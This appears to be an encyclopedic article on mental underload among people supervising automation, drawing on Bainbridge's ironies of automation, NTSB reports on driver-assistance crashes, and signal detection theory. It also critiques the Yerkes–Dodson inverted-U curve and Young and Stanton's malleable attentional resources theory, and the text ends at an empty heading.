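# Mental underload from automation and the inverted-U relation between workload and monitoring

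## What mental underload is and why automation produces it

Mental underload is a state in which a task still needs a person's attention but demands so little of it that performance suffers. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, apply the term mostly to people who supervise automation, such as pilots in cruise flight, train drivers, control-room operators and, more recently, motorists whose cars steer themselves. Many of them describe the relation between workload and performance as an inverted U, in which people perform best with a moderate workload and worse with far too much or far too little. Automation pushes people towards the low end of the curve, which matters for safety because designers still count on them to notice when something goes wrong.

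On the morning of 22 January 2018, for example, a man commuting to Los Angeles in a Tesla Model S hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, had been driving for 29 minutes of the roughly 66-minute trip. The car was following a large vehicle at about 21 mph when that vehicle moved out of the lane. The fire truck was ahead with its emergency lights on. With no vehicle left to follow, Autopilot accelerated towards the 80 mph that the driver had set, and the car hit the truck at about 31 mph. The driver neither braked nor steered. He told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, that he had noticed the vehicle ahead change lanes but had not seen the truck. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the car had detected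 his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of the 29 minutes on Autopilot.

Underload may not be the explanation here, because the driver also had coffee and a bagel with him, he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him, and a witness thought he was looking down at a phone or similar device. A fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 is similarly ambiguous. A Ford in hands-free mode struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph, about 26 minutes after its driver had switched the car on. He had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. In the last five he looked mostly at the navigation screen, and his final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes his failure to respond to distraction that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It does not diagnose underload,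 and gaze records could hardly establish whether he was underloaded, because they show only where a driver's eyes were and can't measure how much attention he had to give.

### From operator to supervisor

Automation means that a machine takes over a function that a person used to perform. The person usually remains as a passive supervisor, who watches the system work and must step in if it fails. In partially automated driving, for example, the car steers and keeps its speed while the driver must watch and be ready to act. The arrangement on a flight deck or in a chemical plant is often similar. An automation failure is any case in which the system does the wrong thing or stops working and a person must notice, even if nothing has broken. In Culver City, Autopilot sped up, as designed, because it no longer detected a vehicle to follow.

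*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why this job is harder than it looks. Bainbridge drew mainly on industrial process control. She starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually monitoring the system and taking over in abnormal conditions.

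Taking over from automation needs skills that supervision does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, but the judgement of how much to do and when fades without use. After a long spell of monitoring, the same person may overshoot, make the process oscillate, and then struggle to tell whether the fault or the correction is causing the oscillation. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the state of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act at once has no such preparation. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is wrong, so it requires more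 skill than ordinary operation.

Citing laboratory studies of watchkeeping, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms can take over the watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Even an attentive supervisor cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the company installed it because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

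Greater reliability makes most of this worse. An operator who works 1,800 hours a year with a system that needs intervention once every 100 hours steps in 18 times a year and stays in practice. If the system needs intervention only once every 10,000 hours, the operator waits five and a half years on average between interventions. The second system is much safer while it works, but its operator is almost a novice at handling each failure. This leads to Bainbridge's final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

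Lack of practice is a separate problem from underload, since a fully alert supervisor can still have lost the skill. In *Staying in Control*, Mark Young (2024), a human factors professor and former rail accident investigator, links reliability to underload because interventions raise workload and can restore attention, and a very reliable system requires few of them. When one is needed, the supervisor has to go from near-idleness to active problem-solving in moments. Young also argues that underload is mainly a problem of automation, because even easy tasks usually keep a person occupied when no machine does them.

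Some evidence from drivers fits this. Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023) said that Autopilot lowered their physical and mental workload on highways. They said the less finished FSD Beta raised it, because they had to supervise it constantly in case it made a mistake. These were technically minded early adopters describing their own experience, so the interviews give little evidence of how well anyone would have caught a failure. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton cite five experimental studies from 1969 to 1998 in which people actively controlling a system detected failures better than people passively monitoring one. These results do not establish underload either, because early researchers attributed the advantage to information about the system that people get from feeling the controls and that passive monitors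 lack.

Automation does not always reduce workload. Young and Stanton describe cockpit systems that leave pilots with little to do in cruise flight, but give them more options and cause confusion about modes during take-off and landing, when pilots are already busy.

### Demand, workload and underload

Task demand is what a task objectively requires of a person, such as the number of aircraft to track or events to judge per minute. Mental workload is the share of the person's attentional capacity that the task takes up. Twelve aircraft in a sector are the same task demand for a trainee and a veteran controller, but they take up more of the trainee's capacity. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) similarly defines workload as the portion of a person's mental capacity or resources that task demands require. Attentional resources, the usual technical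 term, are the limited capacity for mental work that theories of attention say tasks draw on.

Fixed capacity alone cannot explain underload. If a task used a tenth of a supervisor's capacity, nine tenths would be left for an emergency, so the least busy supervisor should be the best prepared. Perhaps people with too little to do stop making an effort or become drowsy. Young and Stanton propose that capacity itself shrinks when a task makes few demands on it, an idea they call malleable attentional resources theory.

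The usual definition of underload includes poor performance, so "underload impairs performance" is true by definition and can't be tested. A useful experiment would instead test whether very low task demand impairs performance, and whether it does so through the person's mental state rather than through something else that accompanies automation, such as lost practice or lost feel of the controls.

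Young distinguishes underload from several things people confuse with it, including idleness and boredom. An underloaded supervisor still has a task that needs their attention, whereas an idle person has no duties. Boredom is a feeling of weariness or lack of interest. Someone can be bored by work that keeps them fully occupied, and a driver in a self-steering car may be underloaded but content. Underload and boredom often occur together, though. Bainbridge described the deskilled monitoring job as "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

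Skilled automatic action can look like underload from outside, because an experienced driver on a familiar route uses little conscious thought. Young distinguishes the two by what happens when conditions change. The skilled driver still responds quickly and well, while underload reduces the ability to respond. The distinction is less clear in practice. In an earlier interview in *Human Performance in the Spotlight* (2021), Young said that underload in routine, repetitive work can itself lead to automatic responding. His example was a London Underground driver who had little to do on a highly automated train except station duties, and who started the train without noticing a passenger trapped in its doors.

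The last related concept is over-trust, or complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants and missing failures as a result. A miss alone does not prove complacency, because someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly and will still miss the failure when it comes. Young calls reduced monitoring a natural response to highly reliable systems. Complacency concerns where people choose to direct their attention, whereas underload concerns how much attention they can give. So a busy person can be complacent about one system among several, and an underloaded person may distrust the automation, watch it dutifully, and still respond late.

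### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to respond

Much of the evidence about monitoring comes from experiments on vigilance, the ability to watch for rare but critical signals. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces this work to Norman Mackworth, whom the British military commissioned in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Over a two-hour watch, detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement, a fall in the detection of rare signals, or a slowing of responses to them, as a watch goes on. The results support Bainbridge's worry about long watches, but her phrase "humanly impossible" goes too far, because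 Mackworth's observers kept detecting signals, though fewer of them.

A fall in detections can have two quite different causes. The observer may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or may simply have become less willing to report one. To separate them, researchers count hits, the proportion of real signals that the observer reports, and false alarms, the proportion of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake. Call these H and F. Signal detection theory supposes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, that the amounts for signals and for non-signals form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Two measures follow:

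d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves. It measures how well the observer tells signals from non-signals, regardless of their tendency to say yes. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, which reflects how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal. When c is zero, the cut-off is halfway between the curves, and a higher c means the observer is more reluctant to report a signal.

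For example, a watch might start at 90% hits and 5% false alarms and end at 75% and 2%. The first two rows below give the measures, and the other two show what would have happened if only one of them had changed.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| End of watch | 75% | 2% | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| Only the criterion changes | 78% | 1.6% | 2.93 | 0.69 |
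| Only sensitivity changes | 88% | 6% | 2.73 | 0.18 |

The observer misses 10% of signals at the start and 25% at the end, mostly because they become less willing to respond rather than because their attention fails. The shift in criterion alone would have lowered hits from 90% to 78%, while the loss of sensitivity would have lowered them by about two points. The observer also makes fewer false alarms by the end, whereas a loss of sensitivity alone would have produced more.

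Hemmerich and colleagues describe the argument that strategic shifts in the criterion, meaning how much evidence people need before they report a signal, explain much of the vigilance decrement better than a true loss of sensitivity does. One analysis found that a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses of attention all contributed, but later studies using the same approach confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. Drivers may also be more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which only 1% of brief road scenes contained a hazard, and viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials.

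Estimating d' and c takes many signals and many non-signals, so neither can be calculated from a single crash. A realistic automation failure may come once in an experiment or once in a career. Researchers can make failures frequent enough to measure properly or rare enough to resemble real supervision, but it is hard to do both.

### Idle monitors and busy ones

Supervisors can miss automation failures when they are busy as well as when they have too little to do, so giving them more work may not help. Some studies find that people with almost nothing to do miss failures or respond to them late. In other experiments, people miss automation failures when they have several tasks at once, and catch them when monitoring is their only job.

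*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) divides theories of vigilance in a similar way, into underload and overload theories. According to underload theories, monotonous watching fails to engage people, so their attention drifts to other things. According to overload theories, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of resources. People consistently describe vigilance tasks as effortful, tiring and stressful, which supports the overload theories. Early underload theories, which were based on falling arousal (the general level of bodily and mental activation), could not explain these reports. Young also acknowledges that if keeping watch is demanding, it is close to the opposite of underload.

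The two views therefore lead to different practical advice, either to give the supervisor something to do or to take competing work away. The San Antonio driver could serve as an example for either view, because his car left him almost nothing to do except watch the road, and he was busy reading a map.

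## The inverted-U curve: from shock and learning in mice to workload and performance

An inverted U seems to reconcile the two views, because it predicts poor monitoring at both extremes. Psychologists usually call the curve the Yerkes–Dodson law, after Yerkes and Dodson (1908), who reported in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* how quickly mice learned to avoid an electric shock. Later writers replaced the shock with arousal, and then arousal with workload. They kept the name, but the evidence from mice does not carry over to arousal or workload.

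### The 1908 experiment

Each of 40 "dancing" mice, a Japanese strain, had to choose between a white passageway and a black one. The colours swapped sides irregularly. If the mouse started into the black passage, the experimenter pressed a key to give it a shock. Every mouse made ten choices each morning until it had gone three mornings without an error. The measure of learning was the number of choices a mouse made before those three mornings.

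Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock. They also made the passages easier or harder to tell apart by changing the difference in brightness between them.

| Discrimination | Mice at each shock strength | Shock strengths (units of stimulation) | Fastest learning at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 135, 195, 255, 375, 420 | 420 |
| Medium | 4 | about 125, 300, 500 | about 300 |
| Difficult | 2 | 135, 195, 255, 375 | 195 |

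Yerkes and Dodson began with passages that were moderately hard to tell apart, expecting mice to learn faster with stronger shocks up to the point of injury. Instead, the mice needed 80 choices on average with the middle shock and 155 with the strong one. With the weak shock, only one of four mice had learned the habit when the experimenters gave up after 200 choices. To save time, they then made the passages easier to tell apart, and the middle shock no longer produced the fastest learning. The average fell from 82.5 choices at the weakest shock to 42.5 at the strongest, apart from a slight rise from 50 to 55 in between. They guessed that the difference in difficulty explained the contradiction. To test this, they made the passages hard to tell apart and found that mice learned fastest with a fairly weak shock. They concluded that the best shock is weaker when the discrimination is harder.

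The original result was three curves, one of which had no peak. Yerkes and Dodson left open whether even stronger shocks would slow learning in the easy condition, because they did not want to injure the animals. They also admitted that, by testing three shock strengths in the medium condition, they might have missed the best one. They attributed the reversal in the easy condition to having only four mice at each strength, yet they called the difficult condition conclusive with two at each strength. The Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen, who has spent years tracing how later writers interpreted the experiment, reports in *En artikkel for alle årstider* (2017) that a 1994 reanalysis by Bäumler found that the data gave doubtful support for the claimed effects.

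Even if the result were solid, it would concern shock and learning speed, because Yerkes and Dodson measured neither arousal nor workload. The closest thing in their experiment to task demand was how hard the passages were to tell apart, and the mice learned more slowly as this difficulty increased throughout the range tested. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that performance suffers when a task demands too little.

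### From shock to arousal to workload

According to Teigen, only scattered papers cited the experiment for several decades, and they used it as evidence for an optimal level of punishment, drive or motivation. The arousal version dates from the 1950s. Physiologists had recently described a system in the brain stem that keeps the rest of the brain awake. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, proposed that every sensory event both guides behaviour and raises arousal through this system. More arousal helps the brain use incoming information when arousal is low, but disrupts fine adjustments when it is already high. Hebb sketched this idea as a curve with a peak in the middle, without plotting any measurements. He credited the notion of an optimum to the psychologist Harold Schlosberg and did not cite Yerkes and Dodson.

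Hebb's most relevant evidence was an isolation experiment in which college students were paid $20 a day to see, hear and touch almost nothing. They were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then grew increasingly unhappy. Some repeatedly asked to hear a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol. After four or five hours they reported that they could not follow a connected train of thought, and their scores on problem-solving and intelligence tests fell. But the students had no system to watch, so they were idle rather than underloaded. For the other end of the curve, Hebb cited people who froze or became confused in fires and floods. The evidence for the two ends came from very different situations, and nobody had followed the same people doing the same task from one end to the other.

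Two researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London linked the mouse experiments to arousal. In Teigen's account, Hans Eysenck used the Yerkes–Dodson law to support his theory that introverted and neurotic people are easily overstimulated. P. L. Broadhurst trained rats on easy and difficult tasks, found that their performance varied with their emotionality and motivation, and called for the law's revival. In *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (1959), J. A. Easterbrook proposed a mechanism in which rising arousal narrows the range of cues that a person or animal uses. Irrelevant cues drop out first, which improves performance, and then relevant ones do, which harms it. Difficult tasks depend on more cues, so they suffer at lower arousal. The mechanism explains panic better than underload, since it implies that a drowsy supervisor fails by using too many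 cues.

Most later textbooks merged the three curves into a single hump and put arousal or stress on the horizontal axis. Research on automation often uses workload instead. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, a review of studies of partially automated driving, plot performance against "cognitive load" and compare the curve to the Yerkes–Dodson curve. Passive fatigue, the tiredness and disengagement caused by prolonged low demand, is on the left, and fatigue from hard work is on the right. They explain the left side in terms of low demand, low arousal and depleted attentional resources, and use the three almost interchangeably. Other researchers, including Szalma and Teo (2012) in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, use yet another horizontal axis, the demands of the task itself.

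| Horizontal axis | Example | What the low end means |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus strength | Yerkes and Dodson | A weak shock for a wrong choice |
| Arousal | Hebb | Drowsiness |
| Task demand | Szalma and Teo | Few events to judge, on a single display |
| Mental workload | McWilliams and Ward | A task that takes up little of the driver's capacity |

An experimenter can set stimulus strength and task demand directly, but arousal and workload are states of the person, and one is often high when the other is low. A nervous trainee on a first night shift may be highly aroused with almost nothing to do, while a drowsy driver in heavy traffic has low arousal and a high workload. An inverted U for one of these four variables therefore doesn't establish an inverted U for another without separate evidence of how the two are related.

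### Plateaus and regions

Hancock and Warm (1989) offered a more careful version of the inverted U in *A Dynamic Model of Stress and Sustained Attention*. They treated the task itself as the main source of stress for people who must pay attention for long periods. In their model, as Szalma and Teo describe it, people adapt successfully across a wide range of demand, so performance is a plateau instead of a peak. When there is too much or too little stimulation, adaptation eventually fails in a fixed order. People first feel strained but keep up their performance with extra effort. As demand becomes more extreme, their performance fails, and finally the body can no longer regulate itself, and they may lose consciousness. Hancock and Warm thought the drop from one stage to the next might be sudden, whereas the psychologist Robert Hockey expected a gradual decline.

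Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, later argued that this model should replace the Yerkes–Dodson law. If there is a single best workload, any supervisor below it would benefit from a little more to do, whereas if there is a plateau, extra work helps only those whose workload is below it and makes no difference to most supervisors. The plateau model also implies that a supervisor would feel the strain before starting to miss failures, which would give an employer some warning.

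Dick de Waard, a Dutch traffic psychologist, divided a similar curve into regions in *The measurement of drivers' mental workload* (1996). He calls the comfortable middle A2. In A3 the task is harder and drivers keep up by making more effort. In B effort is no longer enough and performance slips, and C is outright overload. On the other side of A2, in A1, drivers still perform well but must work against their own poor state, such as sleepiness. In D they no longer perform well.

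Effort therefore rises on both sides of the curve's middle. Drivers in de Waard's studies reported more effort when they did a difficult memory task over a car phone and when they had taken a sedating antihistamine. A high effort rating alone cannot show whether a driver has too much to do or is struggling to stay alert. This is a problem for any curve with workload on its horizontal axis, because the same rating could belong to either side.

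De Waard's studies are much weaker evidence about underload. He assigned conditions to regions in advance, based on what he expected, and the drivers he placed in A1 or D had drunk alcohol, taken the antihistamine or driven for two and a half hours. Only the long drive resembles supervision, and those drivers were still steering.

Szalma and Teo tested the Hancock and Warm model by varying demand directly. They asked 318 students to watch two-digit numbers and press a key whenever the digits were the same or differed by one. Each student watched one, two, four and eight displays in turn, for 12 minutes each, at 8, 12, 16 or 20 events a minute. The first three minutes of each task were practice. The students also rated their workload and stress.

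Detection only fell as demand rose, with no sign of a dip when demand was lowest. Students caught 95% of signals with one display at the slowest pace, and 28% with eight displays at the fastest. They may have been a little bored in the easiest condition, where the average score for engagement with the task was lowest, but engagement varied little between conditions and detection was still best there.

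The same experiment did produce an inverted U for throughput, which Szalma and Teo calculated as the number of correct detections divided by total response time. Throughput was highest at about 16 events a minute. Students responded faster as the pace rose, but above that pace the extra misses outweighed the gain in speed. The effect was small, with pace accounting for about 4% of the variation in throughput. The detection rate, which had no peak, is more relevant to a supervisor who must catch a single failure.

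This is not strong evidence against underload, because even the easiest condition kept people fairly busy. A signal appeared every 18 seconds on average, whereas someone supervising reliable automation may wait months for one. Twelve minutes is also too short to produce some of the effects researchers attribute to low demand. Szalma and Teo acknowledged that the low end of the model lacked direct evidence for cognitively complex tasks.

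### Can any result count against the curve?

The inverted U is hard to refute because its users rarely say in advance where the peak is. Suppose that supervisors catch 60% of failures with little to do and 80% with more. Both groups could be on the rising side of the curve. If the percentages were reversed, both could be on the falling side, and if they were equal, the groups could be on opposite sides of the peak. Any result from two levels of demand therefore fits the curve, and none can reveal a peak. Allowing the curve a plateau makes it even harder to refute, because flat results then fit as well. McWilliams and Ward's table lists at most two levels of automation for each driving study, usually manual driving and partial automation, so comparing those levels cannot show a peak in any of the studies.

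Writers often infer arousal from the performance it is supposed to explain, when it would be better to measure it separately. For example, they conclude that a person who misses a signal in a quiet task must have been under-aroused, and that one who misses it in an emergency must have been over-aroused. Because difficult tasks are supposed to have a lower optimal level of arousal, anyone can also explain an unexpected result by reclassifying the task as harder or easier.

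Critics have made versions of this argument since the 1960s. Teigen recounts that Brown in 1965 thought the law so vague that psychologists should quietly bury it, and that Winton in 1987 found textbooks whose accounts of it went beyond or contradicted the original findings. Teigen's 1994 article, *Yerkes-Dodson: A Law for All Seasons*, showed how writers had attached the law to whatever concepts were current, including drive, anxiety and stress on one axis and learning, coping and memory on the other. Peter Hancock later wrote that the inverted U "never saw a data set it could not explain". Corbett's *From law to folklore* (2015) examined how the law had spread through writing on management and work stress, and found the evidence for it inadequate.

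These criticisms have had little effect. When Teigen checked more than 200 citations of his article, he found that most did not reflect its argument, and many cited it as support for the law. Some cited it for a discussion of how much workload is too much, a subject it does not cover.

Defenders reply that the finding has held up despite the weakness of the original experiment. Diamond (2005), in *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships*, concedes that groups of two mice are unacceptably small by modern standards, but cites later replications in cats, rats and people. If those replications are sound, the weakness of the 1908 data matters only historically. But they would still support a claim about arousal or stimulation, not one about having too little work to do. Diamond writes that the mice improved with "increases in arousal", although Yerkes and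 Dodson increased the shock.

The best evidence for the arousal curve may come from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brain stem that supplies much of the brain's noradrenaline. Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen, in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (2005), described monkeys that had to respond to occasional targets. The monkeys did best when the background activity of these cells was moderate. They did worse when it was low and they were drowsy, or when it was high and they were distractible. Such recordings measure something close to arousal without relying on performance, which answers one of the main objections to the curve. They do not show whether supervising a reliable machine puts people at the low end of the curve. Low demand might also harm monitoring through something other than arousal, such as by shrinking attentional capacity.

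### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the workload version needs at least three levels of task demand, and it supports an inverted U only if performance is better at the middle level than at both of the others. In Szalma and Teo's experiment, students monitoring two displays detected 89%, 88%, 86% and 76% of signals as the pace rose. A curve fitted these figures significantly better than a straight line, but detection never improved as the pace rose, so the result is not an inverted U. The lowest level must also be low enough to resemble real supervision. Otherwise, a flat result could mean that everyone was on the plateau. Ideally, researchers would say beforehand where they expect performance to start falling at each end.

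Results from different workload levels belong on one curve only if people at every level face the same failure, equally visible and after the same time on watch. Busy pilots missing a faulty gauge can't be compared in this way with idle drivers braking late for a parked truck. Failures should also be equally frequent, because people respond less readily to rare signals, but this is difficult to arrange. Szalma and Teo kept the number of signals constant, so signals made up roughly two in five events at the slowest pace and one in six at the fastest. Keeping the proportion constant would have changed the number of signals instead. Using a single failure at the same moment in every session avoids much of this problem, but it leaves only one observation per person.

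Such an experiment needs many participants. Suppose 80% of supervisors would notice the failure at moderate demand and 60% at either extreme. Researchers would need about 80 people at each level for a four-in-five chance of detecting one of those differences, and more for the same chance of detecting both. The median study in McWilliams and Ward's table had 33 participants. Many of those studies tested each driver in more than one condition, which reduces the number needed, but a driver who has already seen the automation fail is likely to watch it more closely the second time.

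## Malleable attentional resources theory and its evidence

Young and Stanton (2002), in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, proposed that low demand reduces the amount of attention a person has available. Low demand could then harm monitoring without making anyone drowsy, because an underloaded supervisor would have less attention to give when the automation fails. Mark Young and Neville Stanton, then psychologists at the University of Southampton, tested the idea mainly on drivers in a simulator. Their experiments give good evidence that automation can leave drivers with less to do. The evidence that it also reduces their attentional capacity depends heavily on one ratio, which could fall for other reasons.

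### From a fixed pool to a shrinking one

In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that attention is a single pool of limited size. People can do two things at once as long as the combined demands stay within the limit, and they do worse at one or both when the demands exceed it. Two years later Norman and Bobrow pointed out that extra attention helps only when a lack of attention limits performance. For example, a driver cannot spot a fault that neither the road nor the dashboard reveals, however much attention is free.

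Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, thought the idea of a single pool of attention was too simple. As Young and Stanton recount, he described experiments in which people did two tasks together without loss of performance, even when the experimenters made one task harder. That should not happen if both tasks draw on the same pool. Wickens proposed separate pools for perceiving and thinking versus responding, for seeing versus hearing, and for verbal versus spatial material. His theory explains why a driver can listen to the radio more easily than read a map. It also implies that researchers can use an extra task to measure a driver's spare attention only if that task draws on the same pools as driving.

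Neither model explains underload by itself. Kahneman and others allowed the limit on capacity to vary with arousal, mood or age. Young and Stanton suggested that capacity also changes during a task, in response to the task's demands.

Young and Stanton's theory has a weak form, in which capacity falls when workload falls, and a strong form, in which this happens independently of arousal and effort. Under the strong form, capacity would shrink even in a person who stayed wide awake and kept trying. Only the strong form departs far from earlier theory. Young and Stanton cite Humphreys and Revelle (1984) and Necka (1996) for the idea that arousal increases attentional resources while reducing working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. These opposite effects could produce an inverted U between arousal and performance. They could also explain why capacity shrinks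 under automation, if automation makes drivers less aroused.

The theory implies that a sudden automation failure can overload a driver who could have handled the same emergency while driving manually. As a made-up example, suppose a driver has 100 units of capacity, ordinary driving takes 60, and an emergency takes 90. If capacity is fixed, the driver can handle the emergency whether or not the car was driving itself beforehand. Now suppose automation reduces the demand to 15 units and the driver's capacity shrinks to 60. Watching the car is still easy, but if the automation fails and demand jumps to 90, the driver has only 60 units available.

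The driver is in trouble only because capacity recovers more slowly than demand rises. If capacity recovered steadily from 60 to 100 over a minute, it would reach 90 after 45 seconds. If it recovered at once, the loss would do no harm, so the theory depends on a delay in recovery as well as a loss of capacity.

The theory is also better at explaining why people respond poorly to a failure than why they miss one. In the example, the shrunken capacity of 60 units is still four times what watching requires, so the driver has no obvious reason to miss anything. To explain missed failures, Young and Stanton would have to show that watching properly takes more attention than the shrunken capacity allows, or that people stop giving the task the attention they still have. The second explanation is closer to complacency than to a loss of capacity.

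The wording of the weak claim is also a problem because workload is a share of capacity, so a change in capacity changes workload by definition. The 15 units of watching take up 15% of the full pool but 25% of the shrunken one. It is clearer to claim that capacity varies with task demand, which an experimenter can set independently. Young and Stanton also state the theory in this form.

### The 2002 driving experiment

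An earlier experiment had suggested that drivers might struggle to take over. In Young and Stanton (1997), *Automotive automation*, drivers in the Southampton simulator used adaptive cruise control to follow another car. The system keeps a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, but at a point the researchers had chosen, it failed to detect that the lead car was braking. One third of the drivers hit it. The drivers had also done better on a secondary task with cruise control on than in manual driving, which seemed to show that cruise control lowered their workload. However, everyone drove manually first, then with cruise control, and finally with the failure. Young and Stanton later acknowledged that practice was the more likely reason for the better scores.

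The 2002 experiment avoided this problem by varying the order of the drives. Each of 30 experienced drivers made four ten-minute drives in a simulator, following a car at a constant 70 mph along a road with bends and straights. They sat in the front half of a Ford Orion and watched a simple computer-generated road. In one drive they controlled both speed and steering. In the other three, adaptive cruise control handled the speed, "active steering" kept the car in its lane, or both systems ran together.

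Whenever they felt they had time, the drivers also did a secondary task, pressing a button to show whether two rotated figures were the same or different. Because this task is visual and spatial, like driving, it should compete with driving for the same resources. More correct answers should therefore mean that driving takes up less of the driver's capacity.

| What the car controlled | Mean correct answers in ten minutes | Average time per correct answer |
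|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 108.5 | 5.5 seconds |
| Speed | 111.3 | 5.4 seconds |
| Steering | 181.8 | 3.3 seconds |
| Speed and steering | 214.3 | 2.8 seconds |

Cruise control alone made almost no difference to the number of correct answers on the secondary task. Automatic steering increased it by about two thirds, and both systems together nearly doubled it. These results alone do not support a theory of shrinking capacity, because a fixed pool of attention would also leave more for the secondary task when the car did some of the driving. Young and Stanton used the drivers' eye movements as evidence about the size of the pool.

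### The attention ratio

Young and Stanton recorded eye movements and coded them for 20 of the drivers to measure how long each looked at the figures. They divided the number of correct answers by the seconds spent looking, called the result the attention ratio, and treated it as a measure of capacity.

Suppose that a driver gives 103 correct answers during a manual drive and spends 94 seconds looking at the figures. The attention ratio is 103 / 94, or about 1.1 correct answers per second. With both systems on, the same driver gives 208 correct answers but looks at the figures for 297 seconds, a ratio of about 0.7. These glance times are illustrative, but they show the pattern. The driver gives about twice as many correct answers but spends more than three times as long looking at the figures. At the manual rate, the driver would have given about 325 correct answers in 297 seconds.

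Young and Stanton reasoned that if capacity were fixed, a driver would get through the figures equally fast whenever they looked at them, and the ratio would stay the same. But the ratio fell as automation reduced workload. They concluded that capacity had fallen too, and that the results fully supported the theory.

Stanton, Young and Walker concluded from this research, in *The psychology of driving automation*, that automation is unlikely to free any attention for carmakers and drivers to use for something else, because resources depend on task demand. This goes further than the 2002 results allow. With both systems on, drivers answered nearly twice as many figures as in manual driving and drove no worse, so they plainly had attention left over. At most, the ratio shows that they had less left over than a fixed pool would have provided.

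### Other reasons for a lower ratio

The ratio measures capacity only if drivers work as fast as they can whenever they look at the figures. The instructions did not require this, and drivers could do the task when they had time, at their own pace. Drivers who are steering manually have good reason to answer quickly and look back at the road. Drivers whose cars steer themselves can take longer over each pair or keep looking at the display between answers. Either would lower the ratio without any change in capacity.

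Drivers may also do some of the mental work while looking at the road. Someone who is steering can memorise two figures at a glance, then decide whether they match while watching the car ahead. The driver spends little time looking at the figures, even though the thinking takes longer. When the car steers itself, the same driver has less need to look up and can keep looking at the figures until the answer is clear. The ratio would then fall because the driver does more of the thinking while looking at the figures.

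Young and Stanton replied that the error rate on the secondary task stayed stable. This helps against one version of the objection, because drivers who slowed down to be more careful should have made fewer errors, and drivers whose minds wandered in the middle of a comparison might have made more. But a driver who works at a relaxed pace, or pauses between pairs, can get the same proportion right as before. Stable error rates therefore do not rule out the simplest explanation, that people with plenty of time hurried less.

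Presenting the figures at a fixed pace would be a better test. If they appeared at a rate that drivers could only just manage at full capacity, drivers with reduced capacity would miss some or make mistakes, even if they tried to keep up. Paying drivers for each correct answer would also give them a reason to hurry in every condition, though it might raise arousal and demand enough to remove the underload being studied.

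The strong claim has less support than the weak one, because Young and Stanton did not measure arousal in the 2002 experiment. Ten minutes of watching a car drive itself might have made the drivers less alert and therefore slower. Measuring heart rate or pupil size could have helped to test this. In a 2021 interview, Young acknowledged that the shrinkage "could also be related to arousal", and mentioned another theory that people at extremes of workload find it difficult to match their effort to the task. If either arousal or effort explains the lower ratio, the weak claim may still be accurate as a description, but the strong claim is wrong.

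The experiment also did not show that a lower ratio harms anyone. The automation never failed, so no driver had to meet a sudden demand, and their driving did not get worse. If anything, speed and distance from the car ahead were steadier with both systems on, because the car was controlling them. These results are consistent with the theory, which implies that performance should suffer only when demand rises. But the experiment that gave the most direct evidence for shrinking capacity could not test this implication, which is the most important one.

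### Cruise control and driver skill

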